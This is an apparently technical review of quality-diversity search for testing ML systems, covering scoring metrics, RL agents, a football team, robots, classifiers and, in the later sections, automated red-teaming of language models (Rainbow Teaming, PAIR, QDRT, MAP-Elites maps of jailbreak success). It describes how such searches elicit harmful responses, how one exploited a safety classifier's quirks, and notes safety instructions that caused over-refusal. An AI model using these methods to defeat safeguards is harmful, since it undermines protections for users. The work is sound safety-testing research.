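Search A scores better than search B on three of the five measures, although it found one fault and search B found three. Coverage counts harmless candidates, so a search can fill most of a grid without finding any failures, as happened in one test of a language model. The text-overlap score penalises search B because its requests all begin with "Find me a", which has nothing to do with why they fail.

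Search A has the higher QD-score because its four near misses add 1.6 to the total. The ranking depends on where zero is set on the severity scale. If the tester subtracts 0.5 from every severity so that only failures score above zero, search A's total falls to −0.2 and search B's to 0.9, which reverses the ranking. In one of Cully and Demiris's robotics tasks, all fitness values were negative, so every newly filled cell would have lowered the total. They added 1 to each value to avoid this.

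A QD-score also depends on how the tester divides descriptor space into cells. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) propose alternatives based on fitness and distance in that space, which avoid the effects of cell boundaries but still need a descriptor.

All five measures can be misleading if the system doesn't respond the same way every time. An archive keeps the highest score in each cell, so it tends to collect lucky results. Qin and colleagues describe corrected metrics, for which the tester reruns every elite a fixed number of times, averages its fitness and descriptor, and places the averages in a new archive. A request that scored 0.8 during the search but averages 0.3 over ten reruns would no longer count towards failure coverage.

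### Whose descriptor sets the score?

Even with a well-defined measure, a comparison between searches is unfair if only one of them has been optimising the descriptor that the measure uses. If search A selects candidates by topic and search B by tone of voice, scoring both on a grid of topics favours A and misses most of the variety B was selecting for, while a grid of tones would probably favour B.

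Ding and colleagues' robot-arm experiment shows how large this effect can be. They scored every method on a grid of endpoint positions. MAP-Elites used these positions as its descriptor, and QDHF learned from judgements based on them, while AURORA had only the unlabelled data from the arms. The scores are QD-scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | All candidates found | Final archive only |
|---|---|---|
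| MAP-Elites with endpoint positions | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| QDHF, updated during the search | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| QDHF, learned once | 54.5 | 31.8 |
| AURORA, best of four versions | 53.0 | 18.3 |

AURORA's low scores show that it did not recover the endpoint positions well, but the grid doesn't measure other kinds of variety in its arms, such as how the joints bent. The comparison is reasonable when the user cares about endpoint positions, as in this task, but testers looking for unknown failures rarely know in advance which differences will matter.

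The two columns also show a second source of bias, which is that an archive organised by one descriptor discards candidates that would have filled cells under another. AURORA found many useful positions during its search but had discarded most of them by the end. Logging every test and sorting the full log afterwards is therefore fairer. Cully and Demiris did something similar for novelty search with local competition by adding each generation to the same kind of grid that the other methods used.

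A better measure of variety is one that no search has optimised. Ding and colleagues also applied QDHF to an image generator, using the DreamSim model to judge which images were similar. Measured by DreamSim, QDHF's images were more varied than those from a simpler method, with an average distance of 0.517 compared with 0.405. This is weak evidence, since QDHF had learned its descriptor from the same model. The researchers then ran a blind study in which participants judged QDHF's images more diverse 67% of the time and the other method's 25%. This is more convincing because the participants' judgements played no part in the search.

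Measuring variety with a different model helps less if the two models work in similar ways. Shelar and Desell's MPNet scores improve on scoring prompts with MiniLM, but both models embed text and may miss the same differences. The 2021 study of image classifiers has a similar weakness, because the same image-recognition network supplied the features for both the diversity score and the fault clusters. In the four classifiers with the clearest results, sets of images with higher geometric diversity, a measure of how widely their features spread, covered somewhat more fault clusters, with rank correlations between 0.25 and 0.39. The researchers did check whether this was explained by how many clusters of ordinary images a set covered, and found no significant positive correlation between that count and the number of faults.

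The researchers also tested the diversity scores by mixing more and more classes into sets of 100 images. Geometric diversity rose with each added class. A score based on how well the images' features compress stayed between about 0.990 and 0.991 and did not consistently rise, so they dropped it. Testers could check a diversity score for failures in the same way, by mixing failures from a growing number of known faults.

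Planting known faults in a system can be the most direct way to measure the variety a search finds. *TopoMap* describes DeepCrime, a tool that plants artificial faults in deep learning systems, based largely on a catalogue of real ones. A tester can give two searches the same budget and count how many planted faults each one exposes, even if the searches use different descriptors. The result depends on whether the planted faults resemble natural ones, and on the budget. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) studied how reliably different measures rank fuzzers and found that results after one hour did not agree strongly with results after 23 hours.

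## What has been found in simulators, trained agents and image classifiers?

Outside language models, researchers have mostly run these searches on systems whose faults they did not know. They counted failing inputs, or cells that held a failure, and compared the totals with those of another method, often random testing or a rival tool. A higher total may therefore only show that a guided search beats an unguided one.

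### Three trained agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) searched for starting situations in which three policies fail.

| System | What a candidate sets | Descriptor | What counts as a failure |
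|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft | The initial force on the craft | Horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground | The craft crashes or leaves the area |
| Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot | The types of obstacle on the course | Average distance from the goal and average angle of the body | The body hits the ground |
| Taxi, on a grid of streets | Where the taxi and passenger start, and the destination | Number of actions before pick-up and before drop-off | The taxi hits a wall or takes an illegal action |

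MAP-Elites needs a graded fitness, so the researchers used the negative of the policy's total reward. Reward is an imperfect substitute for severity because a well-trained policy earns a high reward in most situations, which may include some that are close to failure.

The researchers compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing and with MDPFuzz, a fuzzer that saves starting situations that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. They ran each method ten times, with 5,000 tests per run, and sorted all the results into a 50 × 50 grid. They did not include a fitness-only search. The table shows how each method differed from random testing.

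| | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, failing inputs | Up to +206% | Up to +152% | About the same |
| Lunar Lander, failing cells | +189% | +138% | No clear difference |
| Bipedal Walker, failing inputs | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Bipedal Walker, failing cells | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Taxi, failing inputs | Up to +12% | −23% | −27% |
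| Taxi, failing cells | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found about three times as many failures as random testing, and they covered almost three times as many cells. On Bipedal Walker, it found 30% more failures but did not clearly increase the number of cells containing failures, so the extra failures may not have been of new kinds.

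Mazouni and colleagues counted distinct inputs, though they describe the totals as distinct faults, and they did not check which inputs share a cause. One of their measurements suggests that many do. On Lunar Lander, the states in which failing runs ended were up to 30% closer together under the two QD methods than under random testing. The researchers interpret this to mean that the craft first touched the ground in many different places but later hit the same edge of the landscape. The descriptor records only the first contact, so these crashes fill many cells even though one improvement to the policy might prevent them all.

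The choice of descriptor also affected how many failures the searches found. With four different pairs of features on Bipedal Walker, MAP-Elites always found more failures than random testing, by between 11.5% and 30%, while novelty search ranged from about 20% fewer to 90% more. One would expect novelty search to vary more, since only the descriptor guides it.

MDPFuzz turned out to be a weak baseline. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024), the same team compared it with a simpler version that lacks the part favouring unfamiliar sequences of states. The simpler version found more faults in most cases, which contradicts the conclusions of MDPFuzz's developers. Random testing is therefore the more informative comparison in the table.

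### Random environments

In the 2024 experiments, the researchers fixed all randomness in the simulators, so a given starting situation always led to the same run. This makes the search much simpler but limits it to failures that occur under one particular sequence of random events.

Suppose a starting situation makes the walker fall 30% of the time. A single run misses the problem 70% of the time, while ten runs all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). But at ten runs each, a budget of 5,000 runs covers only 500 situations. The ten runs may also land in different cells, so the search needs a rule for where to place the situation.

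Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues extend the method to random environments in *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, a 2026 journal article. They run tests with the randomness left in and use the results to build a generic descriptor that needs no knowledge of the task. They also examine how much the number of runs per test matters. QD again found more varied failures than a rival policy-testing framework, and the generic descriptor also worked.

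The 2024 study reported that QD improved both the variety and the number of failures, but the later study reports only more variety "without significantly reducing fault discovery". A tester who adopts the method should expect more varied failures, but not necessarily more of them.

A generic descriptor would remove much of the work of setting up a search. After the search, the tester would still need to understand the task to judge whether failures in different cells need different fixes.

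### Variety as a second objective

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, come closer to measuring what variety itself contributes. They extended INDAGO, a tool that tests trained agents with the single objective of finding as many failures as possible. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, adds the variety of the test scenarios as a second objective. It keeps scenarios that balance the two objectives well and doesn't use a grid of cells as MAP-Elites does, so the result applies to variety in general more than to MAP-Elites.

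INDAGO-Nexus found up to 83% more unique failures than INDAGO on a self-driving car and up to 40% more on an agent that parks a car. Across these two agents and a walking humanoid, it also reduced the time taken to find a failure by up to 67%. These results suggest that tests used to seek variety can also help find failures.

The researchers tried several measures of variety and ways of choosing between trade-offs, so these figures may describe the best combinations. If unique failures were counted by comparing scenarios, the count also favours the tool that rewarded varied scenarios during the search.

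### Mistakes by a football team

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) looked for strategic errors in TiZero, a team of agents trained for 45 days to play simulated football. Their method, MADRID, searches for positions on the pitch from which TiZero plays badly. Each candidate contains the coordinates of 20 players and the ball.

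The descriptor consists of the ball's location, which falls into one of 160 areas, and a reference policy. A reference policy is a second team whose play MADRID compares with TiZero's. The 51 reference policies are 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple programs that come with the game. Pairing each area with each policy gives 8,160 cells.

Fitness is regret, which measures how much better the reference policy does than TiZero from the same position:

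regret = *V*(reference, TiZero) − *V*(TiZero, TiZero)

*V* is the first-named team's result against the second. It is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. If the reference policy scores from a position and TiZero neither scores nor concedes, the regret is 1 − 0 = 1. If TiZero concedes instead, the regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. MADRID repeats each comparison four times and takes the average.

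A high regret shows that the team could have done better. A hopeless position, from which every team concedes, has a regret of 0. Regret therefore filters out unavoidable failures, like the rule in *Dynasto* that rejects collisions the car under test could not have avoided. However, MADRID can't detect a mistake that all the reference policies also make. Since 48 of the 51 reference policies are earlier versions of TiZero, they may well make some of the same mistakes.

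On random positions, the average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero was stronger than the reference policies. But in about 90% of the positions that MADRID generated, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. In about 70%, the reference policy scored against TiZero within 128 time steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with random sampling and with a version that stored the best random positions in the same archive but never mutated them. The second did almost as well as MADRID at first, then fell behind. This is good evidence that mutating stored positions helps, but it doesn't show that the archive's cells help, because the researchers did not run a fitness-only search that mutates the best positions wherever they occur.

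Some of the stored regret is probably luck. Suppose TiZero and a reference policy each score half the time from one kind of position and never concede. The true regret is 0, but about one test in 28 would give a regret of 0.75 or more. After 30 such tests in one cell, the archive has about a two-in-three chance of holding such a result. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between MADRID and the unmutated archive, since both store the highest scores.

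The researchers watched the positions with the highest regret and described 11 weaknesses. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot at its own goal, and sometimes sprinted back and forth with the ball for no apparent purpose. These descriptions are much more useful to an engineer than a count of filled cells, but they don't show that TiZero has 11 separate faults. For example, two of the weaknesses are that its defenders can't stop a slow-moving opponent and that its attackers miss easy shots. The researchers trace both to its players always sprinting, so one repair might fix both.

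The ball's location is a poor indicator of which weakness a position exposes, because one weakness, such as always sprinting, can make a team fail in dozens of areas of the pitch.

Realism is less of a problem here than in tests of robots, because the simulated game is the environment TiZero was built for. But the search could place players almost anywhere, including in arrangements that would hardly ever occur in a match. Samvelyan and colleagues did not measure how often positions like the ones they found arise in full matches, so it is unclear how much the weaknesses affect TiZero's results.

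### Robots working with people

Tests of robots that work with people have to simulate the person as well as the surroundings. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) reviews work on this by Nikolaidis's group and illustrates it with a hypothetical kitchen robot. In a user study, people steam vegetables and empty the boiling water into the sink, and the robot successfully puts the pot back on the stove. But in a home where the stove is far from the sink, a distracted user forgets to empty the pot. When the robot lifts it and reaches towards the stove, the load exceeds the force its joints can produce, and it drops the boiling water.

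A QD search for this failure would vary the object positions and the behaviour of a simulated user. The descriptor could be how rationally the user behaves and how far the pot is from the stove, with poor task performance as fitness. The accident would then fall in the cell for an irrational user and a pot far from the stove.

Randomly sampled kitchens would rarely fall in the outer cells, because features such as the average distance between objects would mostly take middling values. Many would also be impossible, with the pot out of the robot's reach or on top of another object.

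The group's solution is to search among the outputs of a generative model, a neural network that has learned to imitate examples made by people. They first tried this on levels of a Mario game. The levels looked like human designs, but some were impossible to complete. Using the fitness function to reward playable levels helped, but fitness could then no longer measure something else, such as severity. The search could also still waste many tests on unplayable levels.

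They therefore let the search generate layouts without restrictions and repair them afterwards. An optimisation program looks for the smallest set of changes that makes a layout satisfy the stated rules, for example that the robot can reach every object it needs. They used this method on kitchen layouts for Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook together. The descriptor included how often both agents moved at once and how often they were stuck. One layout that caused poor teamwork put all the important objects along a narrow corridor, where one agent blocked the other's way.

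Simulations of this kind are slow because each scenario needs several runs. The group saves time by training a neural network (a surrogate model) to predict a scenario's fitness and descriptor without running the simulator. The search fills an archive using these predictions, runs a sample of the predicted elites in the real simulator, and retrains the network on the results. If the network wrongly predicts failures in some region, the search selects scenarios there, and retraining on the simulator's results corrects the mistake. Nikolaidis reports substantial improvements in quality and variety in two games and a maze. It was essential that the network also predicted how often an agent would visit each part of the environment.

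Two earlier studies apply QD to robots. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) deals with shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot control a movement together, and *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023) adds surrogate models. According to Nikolaidis, the combined methods have revealed previously unknown failures in deployed robotic systems.

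Repair makes a scenario possible, but not necessarily likely. The imitated examples help make the surroundings realistic, but the simulated person's behavior is still an assumption. If the simulated user never forgets to empty the pot, the search can't find the accident. If the user makes mistakes that no real person would make, the search may fill many cells with failures that don't matter.

Several failing cells could also come from a single fault. The robot could drop the pot with users of varying forgetfulness and stoves at varying distances, each time because it fails to notice that the pot is too heavy for how far it has to reach.

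### Pairs on either side of the failure boundary

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, argue that a failure matters more when it is close to an input the system handles correctly. Their tool, DeepJanus, therefore searches for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't. These pairs trace the boundary at which the system starts to fail.

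The search was applied to a classifier of handwritten digits and to a simulated car that uses a camera to stay in its lane. It represents a digit as a set of curves and a road as a line through control points, and it moves the points slightly rather than changing pixels directly, so most results still look like handwriting or a road.

DeepJanus has two fitness functions. The first rewards pairs that are far from those already in the archive and whose two members, *a* and *b*, are close together:

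*f*₁ = (distance to the nearest pair in the archive) − *k* × (distance between *a* and *b*)

The constant *k* sets how much the similarity of the two members counts. The second function uses a score *e* that is positive if the system passes and negative if it fails. For the classifier, *e* is its confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit. The search tries to make this number as small as possible:

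*f*₂ = *e*(*a*) × *e*(*b*) if the product is positive, and −1 otherwise

Suppose the classifier assigns a drawing of a five a confidence of 0.6 for a five and 0.3 for a six, so *e* = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. For a slightly altered copy, the confidences are 0.4 and 0.5, so *e* = −0.1. The product of the two *e* values is negative, so *f*₂ is −1 and the drawings lie on opposite sides of the boundary. If both drawings were classified correctly, with *e* values of 0.3 and 0.2, *f*₂ would be 0.06, and the search would favour changes that bring either drawing closer to failing.

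DeepJanus stores boundary pairs in an unstructured archive. When two pairs are too close together, it keeps the one whose members are more similar. Riccio and Tonella added a reward for distance from the archive because the search got stuck without it in early trials and covered only a tiny part of the boundary. They did not publish a full comparison, so this is informal evidence that protecting variety helps.

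They tested two versions of each system, one well trained and one poorly trained, and checked whether the system should have been able to handle the inputs it failed on. For the digits, they asked 20 people recruited online to read 180 images. For the roads, they used an American highway guideline that recommends a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour.

| System under test | Failing inputs checked | Valid inputs |
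|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 99.1% accurate | 90 | 69 (77%) |
| Digit classifier, 84.3% accurate | 90 | 82 (91%) |
| Car trained on 30 varied roads | 142 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Car trained on one winding road | 229 | 56 (24%) |

The check changes the verdict on the well-trained car. It left its lane on 142 roads, but only one of them met the guideline, and by less than half a foot. The poorly trained car left its lane on 229 roads, and 56 of them met the guideline, which is a serious problem. Comparing only the totals would have made the two cars look much more alike.

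Neither check is perfect. Only one person judged each image, and people were much less confident about the valid images that fooled the better classifier. The road guideline covers only one property, and some real roads have tighter bends than it recommends, so a road judged invalid could still exist.

Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus with DLFuzz, which makes small changes to an image's pixels. They measured the average distance between the failing images and a standard image of the same digit. With DeepJanus, this distance was 10.6 for the better classifier and 10.3 for the worse one, so the better classifier tolerated larger changes. With DLFuzz, the distances were 9.9 and 10.0, a difference that was not statistically significant.

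The result suggests that DeepJanus can rank two versions of a system, but it doesn't show how many faults either version has, because pairs with very different pixels or road shapes can still expose the same fault.

### Maps of readable features

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) used MAP-Elites on the same two kinds of system, but replaced distances between inputs with features that a person can understand. Each map shows two features, such as the boldness of a digit and the gaps in its strokes.

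To choose the features, the researchers labelled 630 images of digits by hand and looked for measurements that matched the labels. The correlation between measurement and label was 0.90 for gaps in the strokes, 0.67 for boldness and 0.43 for slant. They dropped smoothness because they often disagreed about it and no measurement matched their labels.

DeepHyperion was compared with DeepJanus and, for the digits, with DLFuzz. The tests used 30 one-hour runs per tool for the digit classifier and 10 ten-hour runs per tool for the car. All the digits were fives. DeepHyperion's totals depend on which pair of features it used.

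| Average per run | DeepHyperion | DeepJanus | DLFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread digits | 1,163 to 7,292 | 43 | 111 |
| Roads on which the car left its lane | 140 to 213 | 5.2 | – |
| Failing cells for the car, with the best pair of features | 53.4 | 5.1 | – |

DeepHyperion filled about ten times as many failing cells for the car as DeepJanus did because it found many more failures, even though a larger share of them were repeats. The last two rows show that DeepJanus's five failures fell into about five different cells. With the same pair of features, DeepHyperion's 183 failures filled 53 cells.

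The comparison favours DeepHyperion in two ways. The researchers counted cells on maps of the features that DeepHyperion was trying to cover, while DeepJanus spread its results by a different measure. DeepJanus also looks for pairs at the boundary and leaves out pairs that resemble stored ones, so its low total is partly intentional. A fitness-only search on the same roads and digits would have better tested whether the map helps, but the study did not include one.

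Zohdinasab and colleagues also used the maps to calculate the share of generated inputs in each cell that failed, and marked the cells where this share was reliably high. The classifier was very likely to misclassify thin digits that lean to the left. This finding is much more specific than an accuracy score, and it suggests which images to add to the training data. It doesn't prove that the failures in a marked region come from a single fault, because nobody retrained the classifier to see whether they all disappear together.

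For the car, the clearest regions appeared on maps that included its average position in the lane. The map with the most failing cells paired this position with how much the steering varied. But the fitness function also measures how close the car comes to the edge of its lane, so the descriptor and the measure of severity overlap. An engineer learns little about the cause of failures from a map showing that cars which drive near the edge tend to leave the lane. The map based only on road shape (the number of turns and the sharpest bend) showed no region with a reliably high failure rate.

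DeepHyperion made sure that roads didn't cross themselves and that digits stayed inside the image, but it did not repeat the validity checks from DeepJanus, which leaves considerable doubt about its totals. Some of the bold fives that fooled the classifier had a closed loop, so a person might take them for sixes or nines. The car had learned from 30 randomly generated roads, much like the well-trained car in the DeepJanus study, and 141 of that car's 142 failing roads broke the highway guideline. DeepHyperion already records the sharpest bend of each road, so applying the same guideline to its failures would need no further simulation.

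## What has been found in safety tests of language models?

Safety tests of language models rely on a judge, usually another language model, to recognise harmful responses that the tested model should have refused to give. They need a judge because no instrument measures how harmful a text is, whereas a driving simulator can measure how close a car came to a pedestrian.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, adapted MAP-Elites to safety tests, building on the MADRID search for mistakes by a football team. Their archive is a 10 × 10 grid of risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and styles of request. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats these steps:

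1. Pick a stored prompt at random as the parent, and pick a different cell as the target. Cells whose current prompt has a low fitness are more likely to become targets.
2. Have a language model rewrite the parent twice, first towards the target cell's risk category and then towards its style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too similar to the parent's.
4. Run the system under test on the new prompt.
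5. Have a judge model compare the response with the one stored for the target cell and decide which is more harmful. The judge makes the comparison several times, in both orders.
6. If the new response wins, store the new prompt in place of the old one.

Unlike the original MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before it creates the candidate, partly because a classifier could sort prompts wrongly and partly because a model left to rewrite freely might miss whole categories. The drawback is that a cell's label records only what the rewriting model was instructed to write, so if the model doesn't follow its instructions, a prompt about fraud could end up in a cell for self-harm. Llama Guard, a safety classifier and one of the two programs that graded the final archives, counted a failure only if the response fell into the assigned risk category. The study reports no similar check for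 style.

The other change is that the judge compares responses instead of scoring them. A score with a fixed maximum can't distinguish between candidates that have reached it. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a version that stored whichever prompt had the higher Llama Guard score. Its archives did better than those from the comparison version when Llama Guard graded them but worse when GPT-4 did, which suggests the search had exploited quirks of Llama Guard. The archive also changed little once the scores had reached their maximum.

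After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the stored prompts successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Every cell held a prompt, so these success rates are also the archives' failure coverage. At the listed batch size of 32 prompts per iteration, a run produces about 64,000 rewrites, or 640 per cell.

### Stepping stones and near-copies

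Two ablations (versions of a method with one part removed) tested whether stored prompts help the search. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cell. Both had lower success rates than the full method on Llama 2-chat 7B. A separate test of the first ablation counted wrong answers to trivia questions as failures. Using stored questions as parents raised average fitness from 0.79 to 0.91 and coverage from 90% to 97%.

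These results support the stepping-stone argument, because a prompt that works for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another. But this also means that many cells may expose the same weakness. The wording filter in step 3 shows how far this can go:

| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, graded by GPT-4 | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU (shared word sequences, lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
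| Compression ratio (higher means more repetition) | 3.10 | 6.35 |

Without the filter, the search reused its most effective prompts in many cells. The resulting archive was far more repetitive, but a tester who looked only at failure coverage would have preferred it. The filter discarded about 24% of rewrites. It compares each prompt only with its parent, so two prompts with different parents can still be nearly identical.

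### Comparisons with other searches

Apart from ablations, Rainbow Teaming's main comparison is with PAIR, which uses a language model to revise a prompt repeatedly until it triggers one specified harmful behaviour. Both methods used the same rewriting model and 100 harmful behaviours. Rainbow Teaming produced 1,000 prompts and PAIR produced 2,000.

| Grader | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
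| Llama Guard | 66 successes on 41 behaviours | 14 successes on 11 behaviours |
| The benchmark's own classifier | 8 successes on 7 behaviours | 1 success on 1 behaviour |

Rainbow Teaming did better under both graders, but its number of successes differed between them by a factor of eight. The table counts final prompts, so it doesn't show whether the two methods ran the system under test equally often.

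PAIR works on each behaviour separately, so its prompts don't all compete on fitness in one population. The experiments therefore show that reusing prompts across cells helps, but they don't show that MAP-Elites beats a fitness-only search.

Sorokin and colleagues tested six language models for unsafe responses, using both a fitness-only search and a diversified search. The diversified search rewards prompts for differing from the failures already in its archive, which has no cells, and regularly replaces some of the population with new prompts. One version draws the replacements at random, and the other picks those furthest from the archive. Each run lasted two hours, and the table shows averages over the six models.

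| Search | Failures per run | Failure clusters covered by equal-sized samples |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 207 | 50% |
| Diversified, random replacements | 115 | 60% |
| Diversified, distant replacements | 120 | 58% |
| Random | 77 | 65% |

Fitness-only search found by far the most failures, and random search found the most varied ones. The study's text reports no significant difference in failure counts between the fitness-only and diversified searches, which is hard to reconcile with its figures. On GPT-4o, for example, fitness-only search averaged 216 failures (standard deviation 17), while the first diversified version averaged 96 (standard deviation 9).

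To measure variety, the researchers clustered the failures from all methods together, then drew the same number of failures from each method. This shows how spread out a method's failures typically are, but not how many clusters it reached in total. Fitness-only search found 207 failures and random search found 77, so fitness-only search could have reached more clusters even if many of its failures were alike.

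### Automatic and human grading

Four of the researchers in Samvelyan and colleagues' study graded 100 responses from the Rainbow Teaming archives. They labeled 70% unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. GPT-4 agreed with the human graders 81% of the time, and the human graders agreed with one another 83% of the time. The researchers concluded that the automatic graders were a good substitute for people. However, two graders who labeled responses at random, one marking 70% unsafe and the other 66%, would agree about 56% of the time.

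The gap was larger when the team searched for prompts that led models to assist with cyberattacks. The automatic grader counted all 100 cells as failures on each of four models. Human experts, who graded one run per model, agreed that 94% and 92% of the cells were failures on the two smaller models and 80% on the two larger ones. The search had used the same grading method to choose its elites, so a prompt could win its cell with a harmless response that the grader mistook for a harmful one.

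Automatic graders can also give different estimates of how well a defence works. When the researchers gave Llama 2-chat 7B its developer's original safety instructions, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 51% when graded by GPT-4, but only from 95% to 74% when graded by Llama Guard. The developer had withdrawn these instructions because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

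### Retraining on the archive

The researchers also used the prompts to make a model safer. They ran 15 searches against Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave 1,500 prompts, and trained the model to refuse the 1,200 prompts from 12 of the searches. They kept the other 300 for testing.

| Test | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out prompts | 92% | 0.3% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |

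The 0.3% rate on the held-out prompts represents a single success. But these prompts probably resembled the training data closely, because they came from the same kind of search, with the same cells and rewriting model. The new search could adapt to the retrained model, and it still found failures in 39 of 100 cells. This result better indicates how the model would do against a persistent attacker, although a different kind of search might find more failures.

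A model can become safer simply by refusing more requests. After the model was trained on prompts from the archive, its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point, and its helpfulness score fell from 0.518 to 0.513. These tests don't measure how often it refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. The study also had no comparison model trained on prompts from another source, so the improvement may not depend on the archive's variety.

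Collecting 1,500 prompts took 15 searches because each archive holds only 100 prompts, one per cell. *RainbowPlus* (2025) removes this limit by storing several prompts in a cell if their fitness is high enough and their wording differs. This produces more training data per search and allows two different failures to share a cell.

### Novelty rewards for trained generators

A tester can train a language model to write prompts instead of searching for each one. This generator learns by reinforcement learning, with the harmfulness of the target's response as its reward. After training, it can produce new prompts without another search. However, it tends to converge on one kind of successful prompt, much as the fittest candidates take over a population selected only for fitness.

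*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier remedies. One adds a novelty reward, an idea from novelty search, which gives the generator more reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones. Researchers measure the difference by shared word sequences or by the distance between text embeddings. Neither measure accounts for how the target responds, so a generator can get the reward by rewording an old prompt.

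The other remedy, called GFlowNets, trains the generator to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If only two prompts were possible, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, a generator that only maximises reward would learn to write the first every time, while a GFlowNet would write the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. According to Wang and colleagues, the earlier attempts to add variety lowered the success rate.

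### Several specialised generators

Wang and colleagues' own method, QDRT, rewards variety in the kind of harm and the style of request. Its archive has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, which gives 154 cells. Four generators share the styles between them, and each receives a particular cell as its instruction. The reward for a prompt is the average of this product over the target's responses:

reward = *p*(category) × *p*(style) × severity

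Here *p*(category) and *p*(style) are judge models' estimates of the probability that the attempt matches the requested category and style. A response with a severity of 0.9, a category probability of 0.8 and a style probability of 0.5 earns a reward of 0.36. With the same severity and style probability but a category probability of only 0.1, the reward drops to 0.045. QDRT therefore checks whether a prompt belongs in its intended cell, which Rainbow Teaming does not do during its search.

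Every 400 training steps, the method redistributes the styles so that each generator receives those it already produces often. The archive stores several prompts per cell, and the generators learn from both these and new attempts.

The researchers compared the methods on three target models, with five runs each. Each entry shows the QD-score, followed by coverage:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
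|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (standard reinforcement learning) | 64.2, 58% | 63.9, 58% | 81.2, 68% |
| GFlowNets | 80.2, 74% | 77.0, 75% | 101.3, 80% |
| QDRT | 102.2, 96% | 93.9, 98% | 130.2, 98% |

On average, QDRT's QD-score was 26% higher than that of GFlowNets and its coverage was 28% higher. Compared with REINFORCE, the gains were about 56% and 60%. Nearly all of the gain in QD-score came from filling more cells, so QDRT's prompts covered more kinds of attack but were not consistently more severe. Average severity, calculated as QD-score divided by the number of filled cells, was 0.62 to 0.86 for QDRT, 0.67 to 0.82 for GFlowNets and 0.72 to 0.78 for REINFORCE.

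Some of the gain may come from telling the generator which cell to aim for. One generator first learned from examples to write prompts for a requested cell. Before any reinforcement learning, it covered 75%, 83% and 82% of the cells on the three targets. GFlowNets covered slightly fewer cells, even after reinforcement learning. The number of generators mattered less. On Gemma-2-9B, the QD-score was 91.3 with two generators, 93.9 with four and 99.6 with eight.

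The comparison also favours QDRT because its training reward and the QD-score use the same cells. Wang and colleagues had another model relabel the style of every prompt, and QDRT still had the highest QD-score on all three targets. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one model's style labels, although the new model used the same 11 styles. Wang and colleagues kept the original severity scores, which came from a version of Llama Guard that had also supplied the training reward. The Rainbow Teaming ablation suggests that a search can learn to exploit such a judge. REINFORCE and GFlowNets trained on the same scores, so any exploitation would affect the absolute severity more than the ranking of the methods.

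QDRT also beat Rainbow Teaming, whose coverage in this study was 40% to 66%. However, Rainbow Teaming started from raw benchmark prompts, while the generators learned from prompts that PAIR had already improved.

### A map with 625 cells

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, used MAP-Elites to map where a model's failures lie. A language model gives each prompt two descriptor values between 0 and 1, one for how indirectly the prompt is phrased and one for how much authority the user claims. These values determine the prompt's cell in a 25 × 25 grid. Two judge models score each response in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score is the response's severity. A severity above 0.5 counts as a failure.

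Each method had a budget of 15,000 queries per target. TAP, one of the baselines, is similar to PAIR but explores several revisions of each prompt. The table gives the number of filled cells, followed by the number of failing cells:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 394, 370 | 227, 146 | 452, 0 |
| PAIR | 384, 291 | 395, 73 | 366, 0 |
| TAP | 261, 255 | 160, 68 | 188, 0 |
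| Random prompts | 33, 30 | 5, 3 | 56, 0 |

The table leaves out a fifth method, GCG, because its published results on Llama-3-8B are inconsistent. GCG reportedly filled 45 cells, or 7.2% of the grid, but had 173 failing cells.

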